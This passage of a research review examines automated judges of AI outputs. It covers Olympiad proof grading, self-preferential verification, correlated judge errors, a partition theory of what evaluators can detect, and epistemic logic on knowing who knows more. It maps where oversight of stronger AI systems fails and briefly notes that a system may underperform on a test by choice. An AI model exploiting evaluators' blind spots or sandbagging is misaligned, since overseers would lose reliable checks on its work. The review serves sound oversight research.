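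An answer with no content is an extreme case of an answer without visible faults. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports that judges passed many answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with average false acceptance rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. The review also describes a stricter judge, a specialised mathematics model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

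### Judging Olympiad proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people grade every step of a solution instead of relying on an answer key. They collected 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were then among the strongest models. The 52 graders, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had the official solutions for reference. They spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and reviewers then checked their work. The graders marked a step wrong if it contained an error or depended on an earlier error. Of the 1,860 steps, 1,080 (58%) were right.

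Pandit and colleagues then gave the solutions to 29 automated judges, six of which are shown in the table. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of right and wrong steps.

| Judge | Right steps passed | Wrong steps passed | All steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 80% |
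| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 95% |

Llama-3.3-70B marked almost everything as correct, and this tendency was stronger for whole solutions, which count as correct only if every step is correct. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct and that Llama-3.3-70B passed 173. GPT-5 passed 46, ten of which were wrong.

The failures look like those *Variation in Verification* describes. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single value and then treated it as true in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case it needed to consider. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both flawed steps as correct. The two best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also caught more of Claude Sonnet 4's errors than of the two stronger systems' errors.

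Judges that were better at solving hard mathematics problems generally ranked higher, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum of that ability. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 out of 100 on ProcessBench, an earlier and easier test that asks judges to find the first error in a solution, but only 2.5 on the same task with the Olympiad proofs. The Olympiad problems were harder and the systems answering them were stronger, so the systems' strength alone may not explain the drop.

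When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at its highest setting rather than its lowest, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75. But when the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged at its lowest setting, a majority vote of up to 16 runs was hardly better than a single run. A judge that reaches the same verdict each time it rereads an answer therefore has little more reason to trust that verdict.

In a further comparison by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. The researchers infer that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks. But this result is easy to achieve, because a judge that passed every step without reading it would agree with the human graders on exactly the share of steps that were right. Any useful ability to spot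 errors would raise a model above that share.

### Judges that share the system's mistakes

A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verification Mirage*, using six open models that answer questions about medical images. The answers often depend on small details, such as which side of the body is affected. Each model first answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new session. On average, across five datasets, the six models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers as correct.

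This could have been general leniency, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. They used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each judge was and how easy each system's errors were to miss. All six judges were still more likely to pass their own errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a judge passed half of the other models' wrong answers, the lower figure would mean that it passed about 70% of its own, and the higher about 90%.

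Judges usually miss these errors even when they answer the question again without looking at the first answer. When Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, the model gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. They also had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, with the model still passing them.

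A narrower check worked somewhat better. When the model's second answer differed from its first, the researchers turned the difference into a specific question about the image and asked the model that question without showing it either answer. The model then withdrew 23.9% of its incorrect passes, but also 12.1% of its correct ones.

In these experiments, the judge that accepts its own errors is the same model as the system, so the two are equally able. A judge can therefore share a system's mistakes without being weaker than it, though a weak judge can have both problems. Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily prevent shared mistakes, because different models can make similar ones.

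Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing in common. The measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

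$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions. A model usually gives each option a probability, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its probabilities, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every question has $n$ options, then

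$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+\frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{n-1}.$$

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, on questions with four options. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right on 56% of questions and make the same mistake on 2%, so they would be expected to agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, the measure is $(0.79-0.58)/(1-0.58)=0.5$. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

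Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions that can be asked with or without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

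In one case, this coincided with a reversed ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

Similarity between a weak judge and a stronger system can raise or lower the judge's scores. The judge will pass mistakes that it shares with the system, and it may reject the better answer when only the system is right. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it harder to find a capable judge that doesn't share the system's errors.

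### Failing to fix an answer and failing to judge it

A judge that cannot improve an answer may also be bad at recognising when someone else has. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with answers to 500 difficult requests, including programming and mathematics problems. They planted four kinds of error, each in a separate copy of every answer. One kind removed an essential detail, so that a command to delete inactive user accounts, for example, deleted every account.

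Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the weaker Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers, once with an explanation of how to fix the error and once without. The researchers selected the cases where a model fixed the error only with the explanation. They showed a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both versions but not the explanation, and asked it to choose the better one or declare a tie.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the corrected version 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both versions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap in ability between the judge and the model that wrote the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro can easily see many errors that Qwen3-8B can't fix, but errors that Gemini 3 Flash can't fix are more likely to be hard for the judge too.

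They tested the link more directly by making Gemini 3 Flash the judge of Qwen3-8B's pairs. It chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the planted error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the explanation. Some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice, so inability to fix an answer may not be what causes the bad judgement. The 72.2% is also still fairly good, which fits the evidence that a poor solver can sometimes be a useful judge.

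The researchers repeated the first comparison with feedback from real conversations, and the judge chose the corrected version in only 54% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. They used a language model to decide which versions had fixed the problem. Its agreement with a human annotator was high for the planted errors but only slightly above chance for the real conversations, so these figures are less reliable.

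Planted errors can also make a judge look better than it is. When the judge compared original answers with damaged copies, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. An evaluator who had run only this test would not have expected the 54.6%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical study of systems that check answers repeatedly, argues that evaluators should measure a judge's false acceptance rate on the evaluated system's own mistakes, because a judge may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that a particular system tends to make.

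### What the judge could notice

A strong system's answers may look clear, consistent and mostly free of faults to a weak judge. Correct answers look the same way to a competent judge. A high pass rate, such as Llama-3.3-70B's 95% on the Olympiad steps, could therefore come from either kind of judge.

Grading several systems in order of strength wouldn't show a judge whether it is weaker than they are. The pass rate should rise as the systems improve, because they get more answers right, but it also rises if the judge misses more of their errors. Trying to improve each answer wouldn't help either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew which attempts at improvement had failed because they had planted the errors, but a judge that had overlooked an error would have no reason to think its revision still contained it.

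The judge might still become less confident when it reads work it doesn't fully understand, even if it passes that work. These experiments cannot show whether that happens. *Variation in Verification*, Pandit and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues analysed verdicts of right or wrong, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the judge choose an answer or declare a tie.

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) allowed judges to reply "I don't know". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 marked answers to 905 trivia questions, which they had also tried to answer themselves. They seldom used the option, and often marked answers to questions they had been unable to answer. When another model had correctly answered a question that the judge had got wrong, the judge marked that answer correct between 73% and 89% of the time. The judge may have recognised the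 right answer when it saw it, but Oh and colleagues suggest that judges may also tend to agree with whatever they read. These models are several generations old, and newer ones might reply "I don't know" more readily.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) did record judges' stated confidence and found that it significantly exceeded their accuracy. Such confidence could still be useful if it fell reliably as the judge's errors increased, because an evaluator could measure the excess on questions with known answers and correct for it. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. A correction fitted on a weak system's answers might likewise fail on a strong system's. Qwen2.5-72B passed 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers and 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's. If it were equally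 confident in both sets of wrong answers, a correction fitted on Llama-3.1-8B's answers would be far too small for Qwen3-32B's.

Most of these experiments also use questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to count a judge's errors. The Olympiad proofs come closest to work without an answer key, but even there the graders had official solutions. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Newer judges are probably better at the same tasks, but the systems they judge have also improved, and the effect in *Variation in Verification* depends on the strength of both.

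## What a pass or a fail tells the evaluator about its own rank

The experiments on judges leave open whether an evaluator could learn from a better test that it is weaker than the system it evaluates. Mahran's partition theory gives a mostly negative answer that doesn't depend on any particular model. He proves that a thorough enough test will reveal when a system misses a distinction its evaluator draws. But a system that draws more distinctions than its evaluator can look exactly like the evaluator's equal.

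### Perception and the echo test

The theory takes as an axiom that an agent, whether a person or a model, replies to an input based only on what it perceives of that input. The axiom also rules out memory, because an agent must give the same reply whenever it receives the same input. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so Mahran counts the random numbers they use as part of the input.

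The axiom implies that whatever an agent works out from its perceptions is the same for all inputs in one group of its partition. This includes an evaluator's verdicts, its confidence in them and its account of its own abilities.

A test consists of some inputs and, for each input, a set of acceptable replies. An evaluator can grade a test if any two inputs that look the same to it have the same acceptable replies. Suppose the inputs are proofs, and the system must say whether each one is sound. The acceptable reply is "yes" for a sound proof and "no" for a flawed one, so an evaluator that can't tell sound proofs from flawed ones can't grade this test.

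In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input, and the system passes if the evaluator cannot tell the reply from that input. The system can return the input itself or anything else in the same group of the evaluator's partition. Mahran (2012), in *Perception Lie Paradox*, had already imagined a conversation in which one person says "hello" and another repeats it. Both conclude that they perceive the word in the same way, although they may not. He added an observer who could look directly into both minds. Any difference this observer saw between the two perceptions would be real, but the observer might miss a difference if they looked the same.

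### Why sharper systems can pass and coarser ones must fail

Suppose the system is at least as sharp as the evaluator, and the evaluator can grade the test. Then the system can pass, for the following reasons:

1. Each group in the system's partition lies inside a single group in the evaluator's. From its own perception of an input, the system can therefore work out which of the evaluator's groups the input belongs to.
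2. All the inputs in one of the evaluator's groups have the same acceptable replies, because the evaluator can grade the test. So a single reply will do for the whole group.
3. The system identifies the evaluator's group and gives a reply that is acceptable for it.

The proof assumes that every input has at least one acceptable reply. It shows that suitable replies exist, but the system may not know how the evaluator groups inputs or may be unable to compute the replies.

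Suppose the system cannot tell input $s$ from input $t$, and no reply is acceptable for both. By the axiom, the system gives both inputs the same reply, so it fails on at least one of them. In the echo test, this happens whenever the evaluator can tell $s$ from $t$, because no reply can look to the evaluator like both $s$ and $t$.

The two results differ because an agent can ignore a distinction it perceives but cannot respond to one it doesn't perceive. This inability also causes errors on ordinary questions. If two questions share no correct answer, a system that cannot tell them apart must get at least one wrong.

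Mahran proves that no test the evaluator can grade reveals more than the echo test about which inputs a system can tell apart. A system can pass the echo test on every input only if each group of inputs it cannot tell apart lies within one of the evaluator's groups. By the first proof, any system that meets this condition can also pass every other test the evaluator can grade.

### An example with four inputs

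Suppose the only inputs are the numbers 1 to 4, and the evaluator can tell only whether an input is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The table shows how four systems might reply in the echo test.

| What the system can tell apart | Reply to 1 | Reply to 2 | Reply to 3 | Reply to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} from {3, 4}, like the evaluator | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | passes on all four |
| All four numbers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | passes on all four |
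| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fails on 3 and 4 |
| {1, 3} from {2, 4} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | fails on 2 and 3 |

The system that can distinguish all four numbers could also return each number unchanged. The evaluator would not notice a difference, because it cannot distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4.

The system that separates {1, 3} from {2, 4} must give 1 and 3 the same reply, which the evaluator will reject for one of them. The same is true of 2 and 4. So the system fails on two of the four inputs whatever it replies, just as the system that separates nothing does. Yet it can tell 1 from 2, which the evaluator cannot do. It is neither sharper nor coarser than the evaluator, and its failures show only that it misses some distinction the evaluator draws.

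### What the evaluator learns

If the evaluator tries every input and the system passes each time, the evaluator knows that the system is at least as sharp as itself, but it can't tell whether the system is its equal or far sharper. In the table, the first two systems give identical replies. Mahran points out that an evaluator too coarse for the task gets no warning, because the passes it gives look the same as those from an adequate evaluator. Harder questions wouldn't change this, because the evaluator would still read the replies with the same limited perception.

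A failure is even less informative. It shows that the system cannot make a distinction only if the system would have passed had it been able to. A sharper system might fail because it misjudges which replies the evaluator will accept, and a system may also underperform by choice.

The last row of the table does contain a clue about rank. The evaluator sends 1 and 2, which look the same to it, and receives 1 and 3, which look different. If the system always gives the same reply to the same input, the evaluator can infer that the two inputs differed in some way it missed. Mahran identifies this as the way a sharper party can show itself. In practice, if two proofs seem equally good to an evaluator but a system consistently accepts one and rejects the other, the evaluator has a reason to read both again.

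A sharper system may never provide this clue, as the second row shows. Language models also vary their replies at random, so the evaluator would have to send each input several times to see whether the difference persists. Even a persistent difference would show only that the system draws a distinction the evaluator doesn't, and that distinction might have nothing to do with which proof is sound.

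When anyone can see a test's outcome, an evaluator can learn from it even if nobody has established that the evaluator is adequate. A person who watches a program crash learns that it is faulty, even if she doesn't understand its code and nobody has certified her as a judge of programs. An evaluator could ask a more capable evaluator to check whether it is adequate, but someone would then have to check that one. Mahran argues that this chain never reaches an evaluator whose adequacy anyone has established, because every standard of comparison belongs to some agent with limits of its own. This argument is too pessimistic about tests with outcomes that anyone can see.

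### Why an evaluator cannot report its own blind spots

An evaluator's answer to the question "Could you be missing something here?" also depends on what it perceives. By the lemma, the evaluator in the example gives the same answer whether it has just seen 1 or 2, so its answer cannot indicate that the two differ. This is true whether or not the evaluator is honest. It is also true of the evaluated system, which can report what it has failed at but not what it has never noticed.

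The result shows only that an evaluator can't find its blind spots by examining the inputs one at a time. This fits Dunning and Caputo's word puzzles, whose players could not tell how many words they had missed. The evaluator could still say correctly, after every input, that it probably misses some distinctions. It could have learned this from other people, as a colour-blind person learns that some colours that look the same to him are different.

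The result also does not apply to two inputs shown together, because the pair is a new input. The evaluator may notice a difference between them that it missed when it saw them separately, as people often do with two similar shades of paint. An evaluator could test itself by marking answers separately, then comparing pairs that received the same verdict and counting how often it finds an important difference. Each such case would reveal a blind spot. Finding none would be only weak evidence that it has no blind spots, since it may miss some differences even in a direct comparison.

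### When another evaluator adds distinctions

Two evaluators who share everything they perceive can tell two inputs apart if either of them can. A new evaluator therefore adds distinctions exactly when they separate a pair of inputs that none of the others separates. In the four-number example, a second evaluator who also separates {1, 2} from {3, 4} adds nothing. One who separates {1, 3} from {2, 4} separates no more pairs than the first, but together they can tell all four numbers apart.

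Even a much cruder evaluator can help. In an example from Mahran, each input is a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. A judge that reads only the final answer divides them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. A second judge that reads only the reasoning divides them into two groups, but together the two judges can tell all 20 apart.

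This works only if the judges pool their findings. If they only vote, two judges that read only the final answer can, for example, outvote one that found a flaw in the reasoning.

Nobody can list the groups in a language model's partition, so researchers have measured something related, which is how often judges make mistakes on the same questions. They convert the result into an effective number of independent judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

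$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the effective number is $n$. If the judges always err together, it is 1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to $3/(1+2\times0.56)$, or about 1.4, independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and going from five judges to nine added the equivalent of only 0.22 of an independent judge. On 51 questions, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators.

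When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. This increase doesn't show that the small models noticed things the frontier models had missed, because a judge that tossed a coin would also raise the effective number. Its errors would be unrelated to the other judges' errors, so adding one to the six frontier models would raise the number to about 2.4 without making the panel any better at telling good work from bad.

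Accuracy is better evidence. Adding the small models raised the number of pairs the majority vote got right from 360 to 366 of the 400, and from 202 to 214 of 300 in a second dataset about safety. Some of these small gains may come from broken ties, because six judges can split evenly and the researchers counted ties as wrong. On the first dataset, a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 got 373 pairs right, more than the panel of eleven.

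### What the theory leaves out

A system that only copies its input passes every evaluator's echo test. Mahran acknowledges this and suggests that a test of competence could ask for a paraphrase instead. The evaluator would then have to decide whether the paraphrase kept the meaning, and could again miss a difference.

Copying causes a larger problem for the theory, which counts it as a form of perception because a system must register every detail of an input to reproduce it. Language models can usually copy their prompts, so by this standard they can tell nearly all inputs apart, and the proof that coarser systems must fail hardly ever applies to them. When such a model gives a wrong answer, Mahran classes it as a failure of competence rather than discrimination, but the theory establishes little about competence except that it requires discrimination.

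The same reasoning overstates how well a language model used as a judge tells answers apart. A judge that could copy out every proof it marked would count as separating them all, even if it passed every one. To apply the theory to such a judge, we have to define its partition by what its marking takes into account, as in the example of the judge that reads only final answers, but nobody knows what most real judges take into account.

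The guarantee that the evaluator will catch a coarser system also depends on testing every input, which is seldom possible. If the system fails on only one of a million inputs, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including that input. Mahran does not work out how many inputs an evaluator would need to try.

Randomness weakens the guarantee further, though repetition can restore much of it. Suppose a system cannot tell $s$ from $t$ and picks its reply at random. If the reply looks to the evaluator like $s$ with probability $p$, it looks like $t$ with probability at most $1-p$. The chance of passing on both inputs is therefore at most $p(1-p)$, which is never more than a quarter. If the evaluator sends each input five times, the chance of passing every time is at most $1/4^5$, or about one in a thousand.

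The problem of untested inputs is more serious for some tasks than for others. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) studies the related question of what an evaluator can learn from a system's answers on a finite test when the system may have seen the questions in training. If the evaluator sees nothing but these answers, it can estimate the system's performance accurately only when a small number of inputs make up most of what the system will face. This is sometimes true of language. In a collection of Reddit text with 3.46 million distinct words, the 1,000 most common account for nearly three quarters of all the words used, and the 10,000 most common for nearly 93%. So an evaluator could test a speech program on most of the words it is likely to encounter, or a transport agency's chatbot on the questions passengers usually ask. New mathematical problems are less likely to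 repeat in this way.

The theory also ignores how much computation a test requires. Suppose a test asks for the prime factors of very large numbers. The evaluator can tell one number from another and can check a reply by multiplication. According to the theory, a system that also reads every digit correctly can pass the test, but it might need longer than the age of the universe to find the factors.

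*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, and a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the original. But in practice, a reader without the key can see that two encrypted messages differ and still be unable to use the difference to predict anything about their meaning. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information by how much it improves the predictions of an observer who can use only certain methods. On this measure, decrypting messages creates usable information, even though the messages could already be told apart. Similarly, an evaluator may see every symbol of a difficult proof, and so be able to tell it from any other, but be unable to work out whether the argument is valid.

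### Capability relative to an evaluator's resources

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) takes the evaluator's computing power into account. It borrows from the study of pseudorandomness, in which a sequence counts as random enough if a given observer cannot tell it from a truly random one. The paper's example is a coin toss, which is a fair way to decide who goes first in a game if the person calling it can only watch, but not if they have sensors that measure the throw and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

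Much of cryptography relies on the same idea. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a strong pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the key. An observer with unlimited computing power could see the pattern. So whether a sequence looks random depends partly on the observer, and Murty and colleagues argue the same about whether a system looks capable.

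In their definition, the evaluator puts a series of questions to a hidden source, which is either the system or an ideal source whose answers are always acceptable. It may choose each question in the light of earlier answers. At the end, it accepts the source as the ideal one or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the system from the ideal is

$$\left|\,P(\text{accepts the system})-P(\text{accepts the ideal})\,\right|.$$

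If the evaluator accepts the system 93% of the time and the ideal 95% of the time, the gap is 0.02. Because intelligence involves learning, the definition applies to a training method rather than to one finished system. The method produces a system from examples of an ability, and the evaluator learns from separate examples of the same ability. The method is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators and a range of abilities, if the gap is very likely to stay below a chosen limit for every ability in the range.

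An evaluator that accepts everything has a gap of zero for every system, so every system looks ideal to it. This is another version of the uninformative pass in Mahran. In this case, though, the evaluator could discover the problem if it had answers known to be wrong, because it would accept those too.

Murty and colleagues also recommend comparing the resources behind the system and the evaluator, including the number of examples each learned from, the computing power used to train them, and the computing power they use to answer or judge. This comparison doesn't rely on the evaluator's self-assessment. If a developer has greatly increased the resources behind a system while the evaluator has stayed the same, there is reason to trust a pass less than before.

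It is a rough guide, however. Murty and colleagues leave proving how an evaluator's needs grow with the system's resources to future work, and they note that outsiders often know little about those resources. An evaluator with far less computing power than the system may also be good enough for a particular task, as the factoring example shows.

Their definition also shows the problem with letting a trained model evaluate itself. The simplest way to turn a model into an evaluator is to have it accept an answer whenever it would have given the same one. A model that always answers a question the same way would then accept all its own answers. Murty and colleagues therefore require the evaluator to learn from an independent set of examples. This removes the automatic agreement, but the evaluator and the model may still make the same mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, frontier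 judges from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

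## The logic of knowing who knows more

Mahran's evaluator learns about a system only from its replies. In *Comparing Knowledge*, the logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets ask what agents who reason perfectly can know about how their knowledge compares with another agent's. If such an agent always knows what she doesn't know, she can tell whether another agent knows something she doesn't. But she often can't tell whether she also knows something the other agent doesn't, so she may be weaker without knowing it. If she doesn't always know what she doesn't know, she may be unable to tell anything about how they compare.

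### Comparing what two agents know

Let $w$ be the actual situation, and let $P_a(w)$ be the set of situations that agent $a$ considers possible in $w$, meaning that her information doesn't rule them out. As with Zoe and the hen, $a$ knows whatever is true in all of these situations, so the more situations she can rule out, the more she knows. She knows at least as much as agent $b$ when

$$P_a(w)\subseteq P_b(w).$$

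Anything $b$ knows is true throughout the larger set. It is therefore also true throughout the smaller one, so $a$ knows it too.

If two agents consider the same set of situations possible, they know the same things. If one agent's set contains only some of the situations in the other's, and no others, that agent knows more. Otherwise each agent has ruled out a situation that the other hasn't, and the agents are incomparable.

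One agent may know at least what another knows in a particular situation, even if this isn't true in every situation. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi introduced this comparison for single agents in *Knowing More* (2009). Being sharper is a stronger condition, because a sharper agent knows at least as much as the other in every situation. If an agent knows more than another in one situation and less in the next, neither is sharper.

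### Two coins in a box

Baltag and Smets illustrate this with a closed box that holds a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny faces up, and Bob learns the same about the quarter. Both know who has learned what. If all four combinations are possible, Alice and Bob are incomparable whatever the coins show, and both know this.

Their ranking becomes uncertain if they also learn that the coins don't both show tails. Three situations remain. In the table, HT means that the penny shows heads and the quarter tails.

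| Actual situation | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible | Who knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT | HT, HH | HT | Bob |
| HH | HT, HH | HH, TH | neither (incomparable) |
| TH | TH | HH, TH | Alice |

Suppose the penny shows tails and the quarter heads. Alice sees tails and works out that the quarter must show heads, so she knows what both coins show. Bob has seen only the quarter, so he can't tell whether the penny shows heads or tails. He knows that Alice can, so he knows that she knows something he doesn't.

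Bob is in fact weaker than Alice, but he still can't tell. If the penny shows tails, Alice knows more than he does. But he can't rule out that it shows heads. In that case he knows that the quarter shows heads and she doesn't, so they are incomparable, because each knows something the other doesn't.

If both coins show heads, neither Alice nor Bob knows that they are incomparable, because each thinks it possible that the other knows everything.

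### Why the better-informed agent knows it

If all agents have both positive and negative introspection, then any agent that knows at least as much as another knows that it does. Baltag and Smets call this principle Known Superiority and made it an axiom in their earlier *Learning What Others Know* (2021).

The reason is that an agent with both kinds of introspection knows exactly what he knows and what he doesn't. If Alice knows everything Bob knows, she also knows all this about him, so she can compare his knowledge with her own. The proof uses the fact that, with both assumptions, each agent's possibilities form a partition:

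1. Suppose that $P_a(w)\subseteq P_b(w)$, and let $v$ be any situation that Alice considers possible in $w$.
2. Alice's possibilities form a partition, so she would consider the same situations possible in $v$ as in $w$. Hence $P_a(v)=P_a(w)$.
3. Since $v$ is also in $P_b(w)$, the same reasoning applies to Bob, and $P_b(v)=P_b(w)$.
4. Therefore $P_a(v)\subseteq P_b(v)$. Alice knows at least as much as Bob in every situation that she considers possible, which means that she knows she does.

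It follows that an agent who does not know at least as much as another knows that they do not. Suppose Bob does not know at least as much as Alice, but considers possible some situation $v$ in which he does. By the theorem, he would know in $v$ that he does, so he would know at least as much as Alice in every situation he would then consider possible. Those are the same situations he considers possible now, and they include the actual one. But in the actual situation he does not know at least as much as Alice, so there can be no such $v$.

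An agent with full introspection can therefore always answer the question "Do I know at least as much as the other?" Baltag and Smets also prove that such an agent always knows whether the two are equal. For Bob, this gives four cases:

| Bob's actual position | What he is sure to know about it |
|---|---|
| He knows more than Alice | He knows more than Alice |
| They are equal | They are equal |
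| He knows less than Alice | Alice knows something that he doesn't |
| They are incomparable | Alice knows something that he doesn't |

The last two rows are the same, which is why there is no corresponding theorem of known inferiority, and the coins are a counterexample to such a theorem. Baltag and Smets also give the example that someone whose data has been hacked typically doesn't know that the hacker has access to all of it.

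A weaker agent can sometimes know that she is weaker. Baltag and Smets have studied cases in which one agent openly gains access to another's database, so that everyone knows who can read it. The database's owner then knows that the reader has all the information in it. An evaluator that put all its notes into a system's prompt would be in a similar position.

Some models also build in the knowledge of who knows more. Zoe, who can only hear the yard, knows that the man at the window knows more than she does, because he knows more in all four of the model's situations. A model can represent an evaluator's doubt about its rank only if it includes situations in which the ranking differs.

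If a weaker agent knows that another agent knows everything she knows, then the other agent knows this too, because it is one of the things she knows. By positive introspection, she also knows that she knows it, so he knows that as well, and so on without end. Logicians call this common knowledge. In this model, then, an evaluator can't know that a system knows everything the evaluator knows unless the system knows this too.

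### When agents don't know what they don't know

Baltag and Smets themselves raise the objection that it is unrealistic to assume the more expert side always knows it is more expert. They therefore examine three kinds of knowledge, which logicians label KT, S4 and S5.

KT requires only that whatever an agent knows is true, so the actual situation is always among those she considers possible. S4 adds positive introspection. If an agent considers $v$ possible in $w$, then anything she would consider possible in $v$ is also possible for her in $w$, so $P_a(v)\subseteq P_a(w)$. S5 adds negative introspection, which makes the two sets equal and gives the partitions used in the proof.

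In S4, an agent may therefore consider possible a situation in which she would know more than she does now. Baltag and Smets use the coins again to show how this affects knowledge of rank. This time all four combinations are possible, and the agents no longer get their information simply by seeing one coin each.

| Actual situation | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible | Who knows more |
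|---|---|---|---|
| HH | HH, HT, TH, TT | HH, HT, TH | Bob |
| HT | HT | HT | neither (equal) |
| TH | TH | TH, HT | Alice |
| TT | TT | TT | neither (equal) |

Suppose both coins show heads. Bob has ruled out two tails and Alice has ruled out nothing, so Bob knows more. But he doesn't know that he does, because he considers TH and HT possible too. In TH, Alice would know more, and in HT, their knowledge would be equal.

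With full introspection, Alice, the weaker agent, would at least know that Bob knows something she doesn't. Here she doesn't know even that, because she can't rule out TT, in which they would know equally much. She also considers TH possible, in which she would know more than Bob. As far as she can tell, she may know less than Bob, as much as he does, or more.

Alice could have worked out more from her own ignorance. If both coins showed tails, she would know it, so she could rule that situation out by noticing that she doesn't know it. The same reasoning would rule out HT and TH, leaving only HH. Bob could reach HH too, because in HT or TH he would know that the coins differ, and he doesn't know that. Both would then know everything, including that neither knew more than the other.

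Suppose an evaluator can always recognise a certain kind of error. She would make Alice's mistake if she saw no such error in an answer but did not take that as a sign that there was none.

The proof of Known Superiority fails at the third step, which concerns the less-informed agent. The second step needs only positive introspection from the better-informed agent, because $P_a(v)$ only has to contain nothing outside $P_a(w)$. So whether an agent can recognise its own superiority depends partly on how well the weaker agent knows the limits of its own knowledge. An evaluator with perfect self-knowledge could fail to recognise that it knew more than a system because the system was unaware of some of its own ignorance.

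The table shows which claims about rank hold for each kind of knowledge.

| Claim | KT | S4 | S5 |
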